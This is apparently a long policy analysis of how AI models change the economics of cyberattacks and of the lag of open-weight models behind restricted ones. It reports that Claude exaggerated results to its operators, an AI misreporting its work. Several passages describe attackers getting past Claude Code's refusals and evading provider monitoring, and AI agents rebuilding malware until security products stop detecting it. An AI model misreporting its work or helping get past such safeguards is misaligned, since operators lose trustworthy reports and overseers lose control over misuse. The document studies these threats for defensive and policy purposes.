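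AI does not speed up every part of an attack. In Anthropic's cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to turn them into money. If each success takes another 40 hours of negotiating and moving the proceeds, that adds 4 hours to the average attempt, because only one in ten succeeds. With AI, the average attempt then takes 12 hours instead of 84, so the gang can make seven times as many attempts rather than ten times as many. The more AI cuts the time for breaking in, the more these remaining tasks limit the gang. Payoffs may also fall, because the price of stolen card records drops if more gangs sell them, and victims will be less willing to pay if careless attackers keep destroying data they promised to return.

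Activists attack to gain publicity or harm an opponent, and they mostly use their own free time. The same reasoning applies to them, except that they don't have to collect a payment. An activist who wants to leak documents can publish them as soon as they are stolen. Activists could therefore use a larger part of the saved time for additional attacks than criminals could, at least while they stay interested in the cause.

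Some early evidence suggests that attackers have begun to try more targets. Conor Sherman of Sysdig told Axios that attackers were willing to try for targets they might once have passed over. Sysdig sells cloud security, and a remark about attackers' willingness is weaker evidence than a count of victims. Ransomware and insurance records could provide a better test. If the economics work as in the example, the number of attacks should grow and the typical victim should become smaller.

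### Whether criminals have caught up with states

Anthropic draws a much broader conclusion from its cases. It writes that the main difference between state and non-state attackers is "no longer sophistication but intent". This could mean that investigators can no longer tell who is behind an attack from how advanced it looks, or that criminals can now do whatever states can.

The evidence for the first meaning is fairly good. A lone activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns against many victims that would previously have needed a team. Guru and colleagues found that the state-sponsored group with the highest risk score in their study used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. CSIS points out another difficulty for investigators. They often recognise attackers by habits in their code or language, and those habits can disappear if a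 model writes both.

The second meaning goes beyond the evidence. Anthropic also reports that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers relied on stolen passwords, deceptive emails, exposed services and devices that nobody had updated. A strong state service and a gang can look equally capable when both use common methods, and the state may have rarer tools that it did not need for these targets. Anthropic also sees only the attackers it catches using its models, and a strong state service has good reason to keep its most sensitive work off an American company's servers.

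Still, some non-state attackers have found new flaws. The activist in GTG-50029 developed an exploit with Claude's help for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites, and used it on at least four victims' sites. In May 2026, Google reported that a criminal group had a zero-day exploit, which Google believed the group had developed with AI. According to Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*, the group had planned to use the exploit on a large scale, and Google said that its discovery may have prevented this. Zero-days are no longer out of reach for criminals, but these few cases fall far short of the steady supply available to a strong state service.

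Google's later warnings were mostly about scale. The September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an attacker, apparently after money, who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up AI agents there. In less than six hours, the attacker planned, built and carried out a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials from other organisations. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* notes that people usually associate this scale and speed with larger, better-resourced groups. SecurityWeek made a stronger claim in its headline, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*.

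"Reach" describes the case well, because the attacker hit a very large number of targets without doing anything especially difficult to any of them. CyberInsider reported that Google's researchers considered the campaign important for its speed and independence, not for any new hacking technique. But thousands of random passwords may be no help to a state service that wants the plans of one well-guarded weapons laboratory.

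It is also unclear how skilled this attacker was. SecurityWeek attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, a criminal group that writes its own malware and has compromised several major sources of open software. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) discusses the campaign and TeamPCP separately and does not name the attacker. If TeamPCP was responsible, the case shows a capable group getting faster, which supports CrowdStrike's claim about the middle. The case would be better evidence that AI can replace a skilled team if the attacker had little experience.

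By November Google had strengthened its warnings. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reported that the company's researchers had found a server with an AI system that turned newly published fixes into attacks on computers whose owners had not yet installed them. The server also held stolen data, but Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into. Some AI-generated exploits failed, and the new tools often left traces that defenders could recognise. Google's John Hultquist said that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a larger scale.

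AI also doesn't give gangs the steady funding and protection from arrest that states have. These advantages probably matter more than they did before for targets that a state is willing to wait for, because states and gangs can now both buy much of the technical labour.

### What the restricted models could still add

Known flaws and stolen passwords are enough for most of these attacks, so the restricted models would mainly improve criminals' chances against organisations that install updates promptly.

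In the gang's calculation, this changes *p*, the chance of success, but not *c*, the cost of an attempt. Suppose the gang's chance of breaking into a large, well-maintained company is one in 1,000. With a payoff of $500,000, an attempt is worth $500 on average, only $100 more than it costs, and the gang has better uses for its time. A model that can find and exploit new flaws might raise the chance to one in 50, which would make the same attempt worth $10,000. Restricting access to such models may therefore do little to protect the clinic, while keeping the well-maintained company an unattractive target.

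At least one criminal has tried hard to get access to a restricted model. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking attacker who made more than a dozen different attempts to reach a Claude model before its release, all of which failed. This is only one case, but it is based on an attacker's actions rather than a security company's expectations about what attackers want.

Safeguards on public models hold back mid-level attackers less reliably than novices. CSIS recounts how one capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. Claude Code at first refused to help with reconnaissance, but the operator got past the refusal and was running live attacks within 40 minutes. That delay matters little to someone who plans to spend weeks inside a government's networks. Account bans may hinder such an attacker more, because they can interrupt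 an operation halfway through and give investigators a record of it.

Attackers could avoid both by running an open-weight model themselves. In July 2026, the Expel analyst told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models required a lot of expertise and computing power. A mid-level group is more likely than a novice to have the expertise, and it can pay for the computing power if its attacks bring in enough money.

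## What AI adds for state intelligence services

A strong state service already has the money, staff and protection from arrest that criminal gangs lack, but it still faces limits. It needs zero-days, which are scarce, to get into well-maintained systems. It needs skilled operators, who take years to train. It has to know its targets well enough to tell which official or engineer holds the secret it wants. After a theft, analysts must find the few useful documents among thousands or millions. The intruders also have to stay hidden, sometimes for years, because a victim who discovers them will lock them out and study their tools.

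Anthropic considers the supply of exploits and of skilled operators the two main historical limits on hacking operations. The shortage of operators has protected many possible victims. *Offense at Scale*, an article by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, gives the example of a software firm with 50 employees, which expert attackers pass over for more valuable targets.

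AI eases all of these limits to some degree. In the known cases, it saved the most effort in running operations and sorting stolen data. It has also begun to help find zero-days. Its effect on staying hidden is mixed.

### Who was using zero-days in 2025

Google publishes a yearly count of the zero-days attackers have used. The latest covers 2025, the last full year before developers began to restrict their models. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. Google identified the definite or likely type of attacker behind 42 of them, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026).

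| Attacker | Zero-days in 2025 | Frequent targets |
|---|---|---|
| Spyware vendors and their customers | 18 | Phones and browsers |
| State espionage groups | 15 | Routers, firewalls and similar devices |
| Criminals after money | 9 | Business software |

Spyware vendors sell tools for breaking into phones and computers. A Google engineer told The Record that most of the vendors Google tracks sell mainly to states, so states were the users or probable customers for as many as 33 of the 42 zero-days. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) gives lower figures for the attributions that Google considers firm: 15 for spyware vendors and 12 for states, including seven for China. Chinese groups used at least 10 if likely cases are included.

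Google counts only zero-days that somebody detected and disclosed, so these figures leave out any that a service used carefully enough to avoid detection. Google could not attribute more than half of the zero-days it did count. Charrier and colleagues think the number for routers and similar devices is too low, because most of these devices cannot run the software that would detect an intrusion.

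Google has not yet published the yearly count for 2026. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws.

### Operators' time and stolen data

The best evidence of how spies use AI comes from three cases that Anthropic has described. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers one, GTG-1002, and Anthropic published the other two in September 2026. None of the attackers had access to a restricted model.

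| Case | Attackers | Organisations targeted | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 | A handful of successful intrusions |
| GTG-20006 | Russian spies, linked to the group Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 | Email from at least eight organisations; drone technology |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators with no known sponsor | About 50 | Access to a retailer and data from an education company and a government agency; more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month |

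Just Security considered the tools used in the 2025 GTG-1002 campaign fairly unsophisticated, while Anthropic called the operation well-resourced and professionally coordinated. Both can be right, because the group relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools and put its own effort into the harness that let Claude use them.

Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In another, it spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting the contents by intelligence value, while the person spent five to 20 minutes.

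If people do only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. But Claude often exaggerated its results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. If checking adds work equal to 20 percent of the original, the staff can run only about 2.5 to 3.3 times as many operations. Even that estimate may be too high, because some of Claude's work was probably extra probing that a human team would not have done.

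It is also unclear how many of the 30 organisations a human team would have breached. The group breached only a handful, though these included major technology companies and government agencies. It apparently passed its access on to other teams for longer operations, which suggests that it used AI mainly to get in and take a first look.

GTG-20006 copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and took the complete development software for a drone's vision system. After several days of reverse-engineering, the attackers knew how the product worked, who supplied its parts and what the company planned to release next. Anthropic reports that the group used AI at every stage, including to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. An intelligence service that has too few analysts to read everything it steals could use AI to get through much more of it.

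The group also used AI to build lists of targets from public information, and it broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. It combined guest records with data from the guests' devices to find Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. AI can make such searches faster, but it cannot find information that is not in any document or device, so a service may still need an informant to get it.

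### Staying hidden from victims and from AI companies

Security products recognise much malware by features that defenders have seen before. Once they recognise a tool, its makers have to rebuild it, which has meant more work for a state service's scarce specialists. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products had begun to detect its malware and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

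Rebuilding malware helps mainly against detection by fixed features. Defenders can also look for suspicious behaviour, such as an account that suddenly copies every mailbox in a ministry, and rebuilding the malware does not hide that.

Attackers who use a commercial model also risk discovery by the company that runs it. GTG-1002 got past Claude's safeguards for long enough to launch its campaign, but its sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect it. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and warning victims. It could see the operators' instructions to Claude, which victims would not normally see.

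### Students with a supply of zero-days

The people behind GTG-10007 probably lived in Changsha, a city in southern China. Two were undergraduates studying computing. One member had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

The group's AI agents looked for flaws around the clock, even when nobody was at the keyboard. They found several unknown flaws in a major security product, and the group confirmed these in its own test environment. The agents also produced working exploits for several families of network and security devices, the kinds of device that state groups favoured in Google's count. Anthropic reports that one workflow found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

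A possible zero-day may turn out to be a duplicate, a harmless mistake or a flaw that can be exploited only in a laboratory. If one in four proved usable, the group would have gained three in a month. Google attributed at least 10 to all Chinese espionage groups in the whole of 2025. This comparison overstates the group's gain, because Google counts zero-days that attackers used and defenders caught, while the group may not have used any of these. Still, finding so many candidates would once have taken a team of experienced researchers.

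It is unclear who the group worked for. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not name a sponsor. Thirteen of the group's agents regularly collected public material, such as US military documents, and another process summarised it in the style of intelligence reports. This suggests that the group had a government customer, or at least hoped to find one. But the operators did hands-on work only against victims in China, which would be strange for a foreign intelligence service, although their automated workflows also targeted foreign governments. They could have been contractors, students building a portfolio for job interviews, or both.

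This uncertainty makes it harder to vet applicants for gated releases. On paper, a computing student who has worked at a security company looks much like the independent researchers the developers want to help.

State groups may also find zero-days by searching stolen source code. Charrier and colleagues describe a Chinese campaign in 2025 that stole intellectual property, potentially including source code, from technology companies. AI would make such a theft more useful, because a model can read far more code than a team of people. The software's maker could run the same search first, but other researchers could not, because they do not have the code.

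### More operations or better ones

CSIS argues that AI has only refined what Russia and China could already do. It gives the example of LAMEHUG, malware that the Russian state group APT28 (also known as Fancy Bear) used for reconnaissance and intelligence collection. LAMEHUG has built-in prompts for an AI model, possibly to avoid detection. CrowdStrike found that the prompts did not make the malware meaningfully more effective or sophisticated.

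LAMEHUG provides little evidence about agents because its developers fixed the prompts in advance. In GTG-1002, Claude could choose its next step based on what it had just found. CSIS considers GTG-1002 a significant development but far from typical. Its analysis does not cover the two later cases.

Irregular's *Frontier AI is empowering the least capable cyber actors* calls the implications for top-tier hackers "less clear". Even without AI, a strong service can assign its experts to its most important targets, so AI may not improve those operations much.

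But AI could still let the service run many more operations. Suppose it could run 10 at once and can now run 25. It was already attacking the 10 targets it valued most, worth 10 points each. If the next 15 are worth 2 points each, the service runs 150 percent more operations but gets only 30 percent more value. The change is much larger for the 15 new victims, which would otherwise not have been attacked. A maker of drone parts might once have been too minor for a service with few operators, but GTG-20006 targeted several companies in the drone industry.

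A restricted model might improve the best operations too. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview took complete control of fully patched programs where Opus 4.6 could not. A service that employs good exploit writers would mostly save time with such a model. A government without them would get exploits that it now has to buy from a spyware vendor, if one will sell them.

### North Korea's thefts

North Korea's hackers steal money, as criminal gangs do, as well as secrets, and they have a state's patience and protection from arrest. CrowdStrike expects North Korea to be among those who benefit most from AI. CSIS describes how North Koreans have used AI to get remote jobs at Western technology companies under false identities. AI helped them invent applicants, disguise their faces in video interviews and do the work of three or four jobs at once.

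In North Korea's largest theft, however, the attackers seem to have needed little AI of their own. Hackers robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on or about 29 October 2026, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, put the loss at more than $6.3 billion and reported that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group.

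The operation began in June, according to Binance's first account of the attack. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal said the attackers had used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers. Everything else relied on established methods, such as a fake job interview and reused passwords. "None of it required a model," Segal said. The attackers may have used one anyway, for example to prepare the interview.

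Automation helped the attackers move the money. The analytics firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 cryptocurrency wallets and found that the funds moved to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Its co-founder thought the attackers had more likely used ordinary automation under human supervision than an AI agent. Investigators and companies froze about $3 billion. The remaining $3.3 billion is more than twice the $1.4 billion the same group took from the exchange Bybit in 2025.

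North Korea was responsible for almost 90 percent of losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026, according to an estimate by the analytics firm Chainalysis that Greig cites. The country's hackers can apparently steal large sums without using many zero-days, since Google attributed none to North Korea in 2025, after five in 2024. Restricting models that find zero-days would probably do little to stop such thefts. North Korea might gain more from a public model that helps it conduct ten fake interviews at once than from a restricted one that can break into a browser.

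### Whether defenders can use up states' secret flaws

AI could also make state services worse off. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) summarises an argument by the cryptographer Matthew Green. Governments often use hacking tools when encryption keeps them out of a suspect's phone or computer, and those tools depend on zero-days. If technology companies use AI to find and fix flaws continuously, fewer will be left for governments and the companies that supply them.

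The same reasoning applies to a spy agency's collection of zero-days. Suppose the agency finds *d* new ones a year, and others find and fix a share *r* of its stock each year. The stock then settles at *d*/*r*, where gains equal losses. The numbers below are invented.

| Who has better AI | New zero-days a year (*d*) | Share lost each year (*r*) | Stock in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10% | 100 |
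| Defenders only | 10 | 40% | 25 |
| Defenders and the agency | 40 | 40% | 100 |

A gated release is meant to give defenders better AI while hostile services go without it. If the agency then gets an equivalent model, its stock of zero-days can recover, but each one lasts 2.5 years on average instead of ten. The recovery may also be weaker than in the table, because an agency and a software maker that use similar models will often find the same flaws. The agency's new zero-days would then be ones the maker is about to fix.

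Attacks that need several flaws would be disrupted most. Charrier and colleagues found that some attacks on phones in 2025 combined three or more. If each flaw has a 10 percent chance of disappearing within a year, the chance that all three in a set remain is 73 percent. If each has a 40 percent chance of disappearing, the chance that all three remain falls to 22 percent. Governments that buy phone spyware could therefore face higher prices and more interruptions.

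Defenders are finding many more flaws. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 in one monthly update in July. But these totals do not show how many of the flaws a state already knew about and was keeping secret, and most disclosed flaws have never been much use to attackers.

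Fixing serious flaws hinders a spy agency less when the software has many of them. If a program has 50 and its maker fixes 40 at random, there is an 80 percent chance that the agency's secret flaw is among those fixed. If the program has 5,000, the chance is 0.8 percent, and the agency could easily find a replacement. Programmers also keep introducing flaws as they write new code. Green's argument is therefore strongest for a mature product whose maker searches it thoroughly, and weaker for a neglected router whose owner may never install the fix.

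The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a zero-day or keep it for its own operations. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that this process should change because of the large number of flaws being found with AI. When others are likely to find a flaw soon, a government gains less by keeping it secret and runs a greater risk that a rival will use it first. A service that keeps the flaw anyway has reason to use it quickly, before it becomes worthless. Better defences could therefore cause a temporary rise in attacks before reducing them.

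### What the published cases leave out

Anthropic's cases include only the attackers it caught using its models, so they probably make state services look more careless than they are. Suppose 10 careful and 10 careless services use a company's model, and the company catches 60 percent of the careless ones and 10 percent of the careful ones. It will catch six careless services and one careful one, even though half of the services using the model are careful.

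A state intelligence service can avoid an AI provider's monitoring by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Lawfare reported that these models were already helping experts find flaws and carry out attacks faster, though they could not run whole campaigns automatically. State services employ many experts of this kind. Friendly governments may also have lawful access to restricted models, and a report on misuse would not cover their lawful use.

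An attacker that uses a commercial model is not necessarily an amateur. GTG-20006, which public reporting links to Midnight Blizzard, one of Russia's most capable hacking groups, used Claude throughout its operations. It may have decided that a better model was worth the risk of exposure, or the intelligence service behind it may let some teams take risks that it forbids to others.

Restricting access to a model may hurt the most secretive intelligence services less than the model's likely usefulness to them would suggest. Even if Anthropic offered Mythos to everyone, a Russian or Chinese service might use it only to look for flaws in common software, as thousands of legitimate researchers do, and not for operations it had to keep secret from an American company.

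## How soon attackers can use an equivalent open model

Developers have less control over open-weight models than over any other substitute for a restricted model, because nobody can recall an open-weight model or ban its users. A restriction stops delaying an attacker once an open model can do the same job and the attacker can run it. The attacker may not be able to run such a model until long after its release, because the largest open models need a lot of hardware.

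### How AISI measures the lag

AISI gives open and closed models the same hacking tasks. For each open model, it looks for the closed model that did about equally well and counts the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

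The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that suit someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security to ones that require more than ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched Opus 4.5, five months older.

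The higher figure comes from AISI's 32-step cyber range, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, so on average it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best hacking models even when it was new. AISI treats the range as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

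Open models were cheaper to run. A run of 100 million tokens on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy 71 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run. If each run had a 2 percent chance of success, at least one of the 71 would succeed about 76 percent of the time. But if the model lacks a skill the attack requires, all 71 runs will fail at the same step. Repeated failures would also give a real company more chances to notice the attack.

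Other measurements roughly agree. The research group Epoch AI combines several hacking tests into one index. The best open model on it is GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The lag in general ability seems to be shorter. Epoch AI found an average of four months for the first part of 2026, and Hugging Face found two to five months on some tests, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. A strong result on a general benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how well an open model can hack.

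### A short lag can hide a large gap

An open model's lag is the number of months since closed models were equally good, so it doesn't measure how much closed models have improved in that time. GLM-5.2 matched the closed models of February 2026, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made two of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that its estimate of the lag could not be used to predict whether open models would make the same jump.

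The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. But the newer closed models did far better than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, one of the tests in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In this test, a model has to build the most powerful exploit it can from each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Mythos Preview 57 percent.

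The next leading open model was Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (Xinhua, 2026). K3 ranked third in the world for general ability, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI and CAISI jointly tested its hacking ability, and CAISI (2026) published the results. The overall ExploitBench score for the US models comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

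| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Step reached on the 32-step range | 17 | 28.5 |
| Overall ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks with full code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

Full code execution means the attacker can make the target run any program. The overall score also gives credit for earlier stages, such as making the browser crash, and K3's 32 percent came entirely from those. K3 produced no working browser exploit in the 41 tasks, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 7 percent, so a patient attacker might occasionally have succeeded.

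K3 did better at moving through a network. It completed the whole range in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it a way in. The testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards, so the comparison shows what a vetted user might get from those models. An attacker with an ordinary account would have got less. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

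AISI's estimate of how fast models improve gives a rough way to convert a lag in months into a gap in ability. If the length of the tasks that leading models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model *m* months behind can handle tasks that are shorter by a factor of 2^(*m*/4.7). That factor is about 1.8 for a lag of 4 months and about 2.8 for 7 months. When the best closed model can reliably do a task that takes an expert ten hours, the best open model would manage tasks of 3.6 to 5.5 hours.

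The result depends heavily on the pace of progress. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. At that rate, the same lag would mean a gap of only 1.4 to 1.8 times. The formula also assumes steady growth, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend of doubling every 4.7 months. Just after such a jump, the gap is larger than the formula gives.

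### Open models at the end of 2026

Moonshot launched a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and released the weights in November. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) describes it as the world's largest open model by number of parameters. On 8 December, AISI reported that it had caught up with Claude Mythos 5, one of the restricted models. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) compares them on three new ranges with stronger security measures than the old ones. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the results.

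| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, a small company network | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Completed in 2 of 10 attempts |
| A harder version of Doing Life | Completed once | Came close |
| Zero Energy, the hardest range | Not completed | Not completed |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. On the first range, K3.1 Pro's true success rate could be between about 7 and 65 percent, and Mythos 5's between about 3 and 56 percent. But the results do show that the two are at a similar level, which is enough to matter for the restriction. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

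Anyone could download a comparable model five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, the first Glasswing partners had a lead of about seven months for this kind of attack. That fits Just Security's spring forecast that rivals would catch up within months.

The lead may have lasted longer for other kinds of attack. The ranges mostly test whether a model can work its way through a network, which K3 could already do to some extent in July. K3 was weakest at writing exploits for a modern browser, and a good result on the ranges does not show that K3.1 Pro has overcome this weakness. An attacker who wants to break into an up-to-date phone might therefore still lack a good enough open model when a ransomware gang already has one.

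Closed models have also improved. Martin reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have both completed Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027. AISI thinks the lag between open and closed models "has broadly held" since July. If so, developers can still keep their newest closed models a few months ahead, but the open models attackers can download keep getting more dangerous.

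### Who can run a very large model

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic model of open releases, treats an attacker as having effective access to an AI model only when its weights and everything needed to run them are available. Commey gives Kimi K3 as an example of a release that needs a lot of computing power.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the model fills 2.8 terabytes. A high-end AI chip such as Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 20 of them just to hold the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips, which leaves room for the model's working memory and lets it answer at a useful speed.

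Few attackers own 64 such chips, but many could rent them. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, renting them would cost about $4,600 a day, or $138,000 a month. A ransomware gang that expects a payoff of $500,000 from a large company could afford a few days. An activist probably could not, and a novice would not know how to set up the system.

| Attacker | Likely way to run a model of K3's size | Main obstacle |
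|---|---|---|
| Strong state service | Its own or its government's data centre | Competition for scarce chips |
| State service with a small budget | Rented servers, perhaps abroad | Cost, and a foreign company that could notice |
| Ransomware gang | Rented servers, or a hosting company that charges by the token | Setting it up, or being cut off by the host |
| Activist or novice | A hosting company, or a much smaller model on a home computer | Little money and skill |

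Hosting companies make the hardware much less of an obstacle. Once Moonshot has published the weights, any company with enough chips can run the model and sell access to it. The host shares its chips among many customers, so each pays only for the tokens it uses. Hosts can also make a model more widely available after its first release. Krywko (2026) reported in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions three days after K3's launch because it lacked computing capacity. Other hosts could add capacity only after they had the weights.

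An attacker who uses an open model through a hosting company has less secrecy than one who runs the model themselves. The host may not check the attacker's requests, but it can read them and close the account, much as Anthropic or OpenAI can. An attacker who is cut off can use the same model through another host, which is impossible if only one company runs the model.

Attackers with less money can use smaller models. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, has about a hundredth as many parameters as K3, and a compressed copy fits on a good gaming computer. The beginner who breached 14 companies used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) thinks that by June the same person could have automated the attacks just as well with an older Qwen model on a local machine. Uren concludes that ordinary hacking no longer requires a leading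 model.

The delay between download and use is therefore shortest for strong state services, which can run the largest model almost at once, and for attackers with easy targets, who can manage with a small one. It is longest for attackers who need the largest model but lack the hardware and staff to run it well. A good hosting market could cut their wait from months to days.

### Whether the harness matters more than the model

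Some researchers think a good harness and a skilled operator can make up for a weaker model, so comparing models alone doesn't measure what attackers can do. If they are right, attackers did not need to wait for K3.1 Pro.

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, tested this with a model of only 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer. They planted nine weaknesses in a program. The model found all nine when its harness included hand-written search patterns, a collection of ready-made exploits and an automatic check for crashes. Without the hand-made parts, none of its findings produced a confirmed crash, although it pointed to the right line of code for two of the nine.

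This shows that the result came almost entirely from the harness and the people who built it. They knew what kinds of weakness to look for, which a real attacker often doesn't. AgentFlow, a study that Riegler and colleagues cite, is closer to a real attack. It used a program to redesign the harness repeatedly while the model stayed the same. With the resulting harness, an open-weight model found ten zero-days in a major web browser, two of them critical, and the browser's maker confirmed all ten. Even with this harness, the search needed a lot of computing power, taking a week on 192 graphics chips.

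AgentFlow also reports that the same model solved between 20 and 80 percent of 89 command-line tasks, depending on the harness. That range is larger than the gap between K3 and the best US models on ExploitBench, though the two tests are too different to compare directly. Even so, AISI's figures for the lag clearly depend on the harness it uses. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them.

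The best-known evidence that the harness matters comes from AISLE, the company whose replication of Anthropic's examples Schneier and Lie mentioned. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company took flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview, cut out the relevant code and asked small, cheap models to look for problems in it. The main flaw was in FreeBSD, an operating system that runs many servers. All eight models found it, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully worked out a subtler flaw, which had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

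Fort accepts that this does not show that open models could find the flaws and build the exploits on their own. Choosing the right piece of code is a large part of the work when a program has hundreds of thousands of files. In a separate test, the security company Semgrep gave models whole files instead of selected pieces of code. *Needles and haystacks* reports that neither the open models nor the leading public ones gave a completely correct account of the OpenBSD flaw. Qwen 3.6-plus, an open-source model, came closest. It picked out the right function in all eight attempts but treated it as the main problem in only one.

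The small models also raised many false alarms. When AISLE showed six of them the FreeBSD code after the fix, only one recognised in all three runs that the flaw was gone. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw, and a model flags all ten but also wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest. It would raise about 20,000 alarms, or 2,000 for every real flaw. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each alarm, finding a single flaw would take about 500 hours. Ten analysts at a state service could do that in little more than a week, while a lone activist would need three months of full-time work.

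A good harness can do much of this checking automatically. AISLE sells one, so it has an interest in concluding that the system matters more than the model. But since mid-2025 its system has found more than 180 flaws that outsiders confirmed, including 15 in OpenSSL, which protects much of the internet's traffic. AISLE used several companies' models, and Anthropic's were not consistently better than the others. AISLE later pointed to a ranking by the University of California, Berkeley, that put it first in three of eight categories of AI-assisted discovery. Evidently, an expert team with public models could find serious flaws well before April 2026.

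Aspen Digital argues from results like these that restricting models may become less and less effective, and that the US government should instead help defenders get models, harnesses and training. It cites Niels Provos, a security researcher who reproduced some of Mythos Preview's findings with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a harness. Riegler and colleagues consider restrictions necessary but insufficient, and want whoever builds a harness to be responsible for assessing what it can do.

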